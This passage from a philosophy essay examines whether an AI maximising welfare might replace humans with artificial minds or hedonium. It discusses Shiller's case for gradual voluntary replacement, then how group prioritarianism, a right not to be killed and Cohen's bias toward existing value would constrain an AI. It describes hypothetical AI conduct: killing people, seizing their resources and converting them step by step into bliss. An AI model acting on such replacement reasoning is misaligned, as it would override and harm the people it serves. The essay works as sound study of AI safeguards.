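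3. These minds will get better lives out of the same resources than humans do.
4. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller takes the first two for granted. If they are true, the third is plausible for much the same reasons that hedonium could outdo people.

The case for the fourth starts from climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich themselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even though their choices affect who will be born. Shiller argues that if they are right, they should also accept sacrifices to make the future better. When every policy brings different people into existence, no particular person's welfare goes up or down, so a duty not to lower future welfare can only mean a duty not to choose the lower of two levels, which is also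 a duty to choose the higher one. Shiller adds that almost any large policy will have some bad effects in the distant future, so nobody could act unless good effects could make up for them.

Shiller considers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make lives better, designers could give artificial minds the most beneficial amount of both. People could try to perfect themselves instead, but that would probably be harder than designing new minds, and they would still need more resources than artificial minds. If human beings add valuable diversity, artificial minds could be more varied still, and a few small human communities could remain.

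This proposal is much gentler than turning people into hedonium. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and expects humanity to disappear through people having artificial children or through each generation being smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller calls this the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't claim that anyone is obligated to do it or that the law should stop people from having natural children.

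The argument's weak point is the size of the sacrifice. Clare has to wait two months to have a child of her own, while Shiller asks everyone to give up human descendants. The fourth premise applies only if that sacrifice is comparatively small. It would be enormous for people who share the view in *Why I am not a successionist*. Others might come to love an artificial child as their own and hardly feel the loss.

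A mandate to serve existing people forbids killing them to make room for successors, which Shiller also rules out. But it gives no reason to prefer human children to artificial ones, or the reverse, except where the choice affects people already alive. People who wanted the human species to continue would need to get the AI to serve that wish as well.

### Three other grounds for protecting people

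Some philosophers have tried to protect people, or valuable things in general, without a person-affecting view. Frank Hong gives priority to groups that are worse off. Others appeal to an individual right not to be killed. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping existing valuable things, even when something better could replace them. The table compares how well each ground works alone.

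| Ground | Sudden replacement | Replacement in two stages | Gradual conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to worse-off groups | Gives no reason for it, but doesn't forbid it | Saves the group, but perhaps few of its members | Allows it if everyone changes together |
| Right not to be killed | Stops it | Stops the killing, but not the loss of resources | Stops it only if some step kills |
| Bias toward existing value | Stops it unless the gain is large enough | Same limit, and newcomers gain equal protection | Stops changes that break with a person's past, unless the gain is large enough |

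### Priority to the worse-off group

Hong wants an argument that will persuade welfarists, who think only welfare matters. Most welfarist theories favor replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who each have a hundred times as much welfare, and repeating the exchange until no humans are left. Giving extra weight to the worst-off doesn't prevent this, because each exchange still adds value.

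Hong's group prioritarianism applies the extra weight to groups. The value of a population is

O = g(w_s) + g(w_h),

where w_s is the total welfare of the super-beneficiaries, w_h is the total welfare of the humans, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. The more welfare a group has, the less a further unit adds. If super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources and g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent of all resources. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half.

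In the two-stage example, the humans had 8 billion units of resources and the new minds had 800 million. With the square root, the humans would keep about 8.8 million units. Like eigenism, the theory values a community without guaranteeing anything to each of its members. Since only the group's total counts, the AI could let 8.8 million people keep their full share and allow everyone else to die. With the logarithm, the humans would keep 4.4 billion units and lose almost half of what they had.

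Hong also holds that populations made up of different groups are not comparable. Creating super-beneficiaries therefore doesn't improve a world that contains only humans, and an AI has no reason to do it. But if the AI replaced everyone in one operation, the result would not be comparable with the original world either, so the theory wouldn't imply that it was worse. Hong accepts a similar result about oppression. If a society splits into two groups because it starts to mistreat bald people, the theory doesn't imply that this makes things worse.

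Gradual conversion is an even harder case for the theory. Hong suggests separating groups by the features that explain large differences in welfare. If an AI made everyone more blissful at the same pace, no such difference would appear, so there would be only one group throughout, and its welfare would keep rising.

### A right not to be killed

A right not to be killed protects each person separately, so an AI that respected it could not kill a billion people to benefit the other seven billion. The size of the benefit would make no difference unless the right had an exception for extreme cases. New minds would have rights of their own, but their welfare would not override anyone else's right not to be killed.

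The main gap in the right not to be killed is in the second stage of a two-stage replacement. An AI could leave everyone alive but take their land, energy and medicine for minds that would benefit more. To prevent this, people would also need rights to property or aid, which are more controversial. Once the newcomers exist, they might claim the same rights, so humans could not assume that they would keep everything.

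The safeguard's wording also matters. If designers tell the AI to minimize violations, it may kill one person to prevent someone else from killing two. A flat ban on killing, like a ban on drugging people by force, would not stop another AI from turning people into hedonium. Designers could cover both dangers by limiting the AI's own conduct and giving it a duty to protect people from others, though that duty would need limits too.

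Rights offer little protection against gradual conversion when people agree to it. Maria can waive her right to be left alone, and if her mood is improved in ten small steps, no single step looks like killing her. Rights also give us no objection to Parfit's thousand-year case, because everyone chooses the long life and the people who are never born have no right to be born.

### Keeping what already has value

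*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) illustrates Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful Eve. Cohen would say Michelangelo should have kept *David*. Anyone happy to make the exchange treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen calls the value a thing has as the thing it is "particular value", and distinguishes it from "personal value", which something like an old wedding dress has for its owner. People have both, since they are valuable and matter to one another.

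This explains well why hedonium is no substitute for the people it replaces, but the protection is limited. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, states the condition for replacing x with y as

y − x > Δ(x),

where x and y stand for the value in each thing and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets because it already exists. In the example of 8 billion people, hedonium offers a gain of 7,992 trillion units. To prevent the exchange, the bias would have to be worth at least 999 times as much as the welfare it protects.

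Bader also notes that a replacement gains the same protection as soon as it exists. People who regretted the prospect of losing *David* would then have as much reason to keep the Eve that replaced it. The bias also covers things that don't exist yet but will exist whatever anyone does, so once an AI had made the arrival of digital minds inevitable, those minds would have the same standing as the humans. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias, so the humans couldn't rely on it if the newcomers had a just claim to some of the humans' resources.

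Quigley later based the bias on people's feelings, arguing in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) that people become attached to things in their lives and that breaking these attachments hurts. This explains why families keep an old dog when they could have a better one, but it would be a poor defense against an AI that killed everyone at once, since nobody would be left to feel the loss.

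The bias is more useful against gradual conversion. Cohen imagined a man replacing defective pieces of his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene ghastly. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* accepts that some changes fail to respect what exists, but denies that this depends on their speed. A glass tower in the middle of an old Oxford college would spoil it even if it took decades to build, whereas installing electric lighting in a week would do no harm. A change respects what exists if it is "organic", meaning that it keeps enough of the thing's form, function and connection with its past.

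By this test, Maria may take a drug that cures her envy and saves her marriage. She may also live much longer, since that preserves her. The slow path to permanent bliss fails the test because by the end she has given up her husband, her work and nearly everything else that connects her with her past. The number of steps makes no difference, which is an advantage over rules that check each step separately.

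A large enough gain would still outweigh the bias, and hedonium offers a very large one. Bader suggests avoiding this by treating existing things as having a status that others must respect, rather than extra value to be weighed. Designers who applied this to people could forbid an AI to break with a person's past, however much pleasure the break would produce. They would still have to explain what counts as a break, and *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* leaves the exact limits of organic change open.
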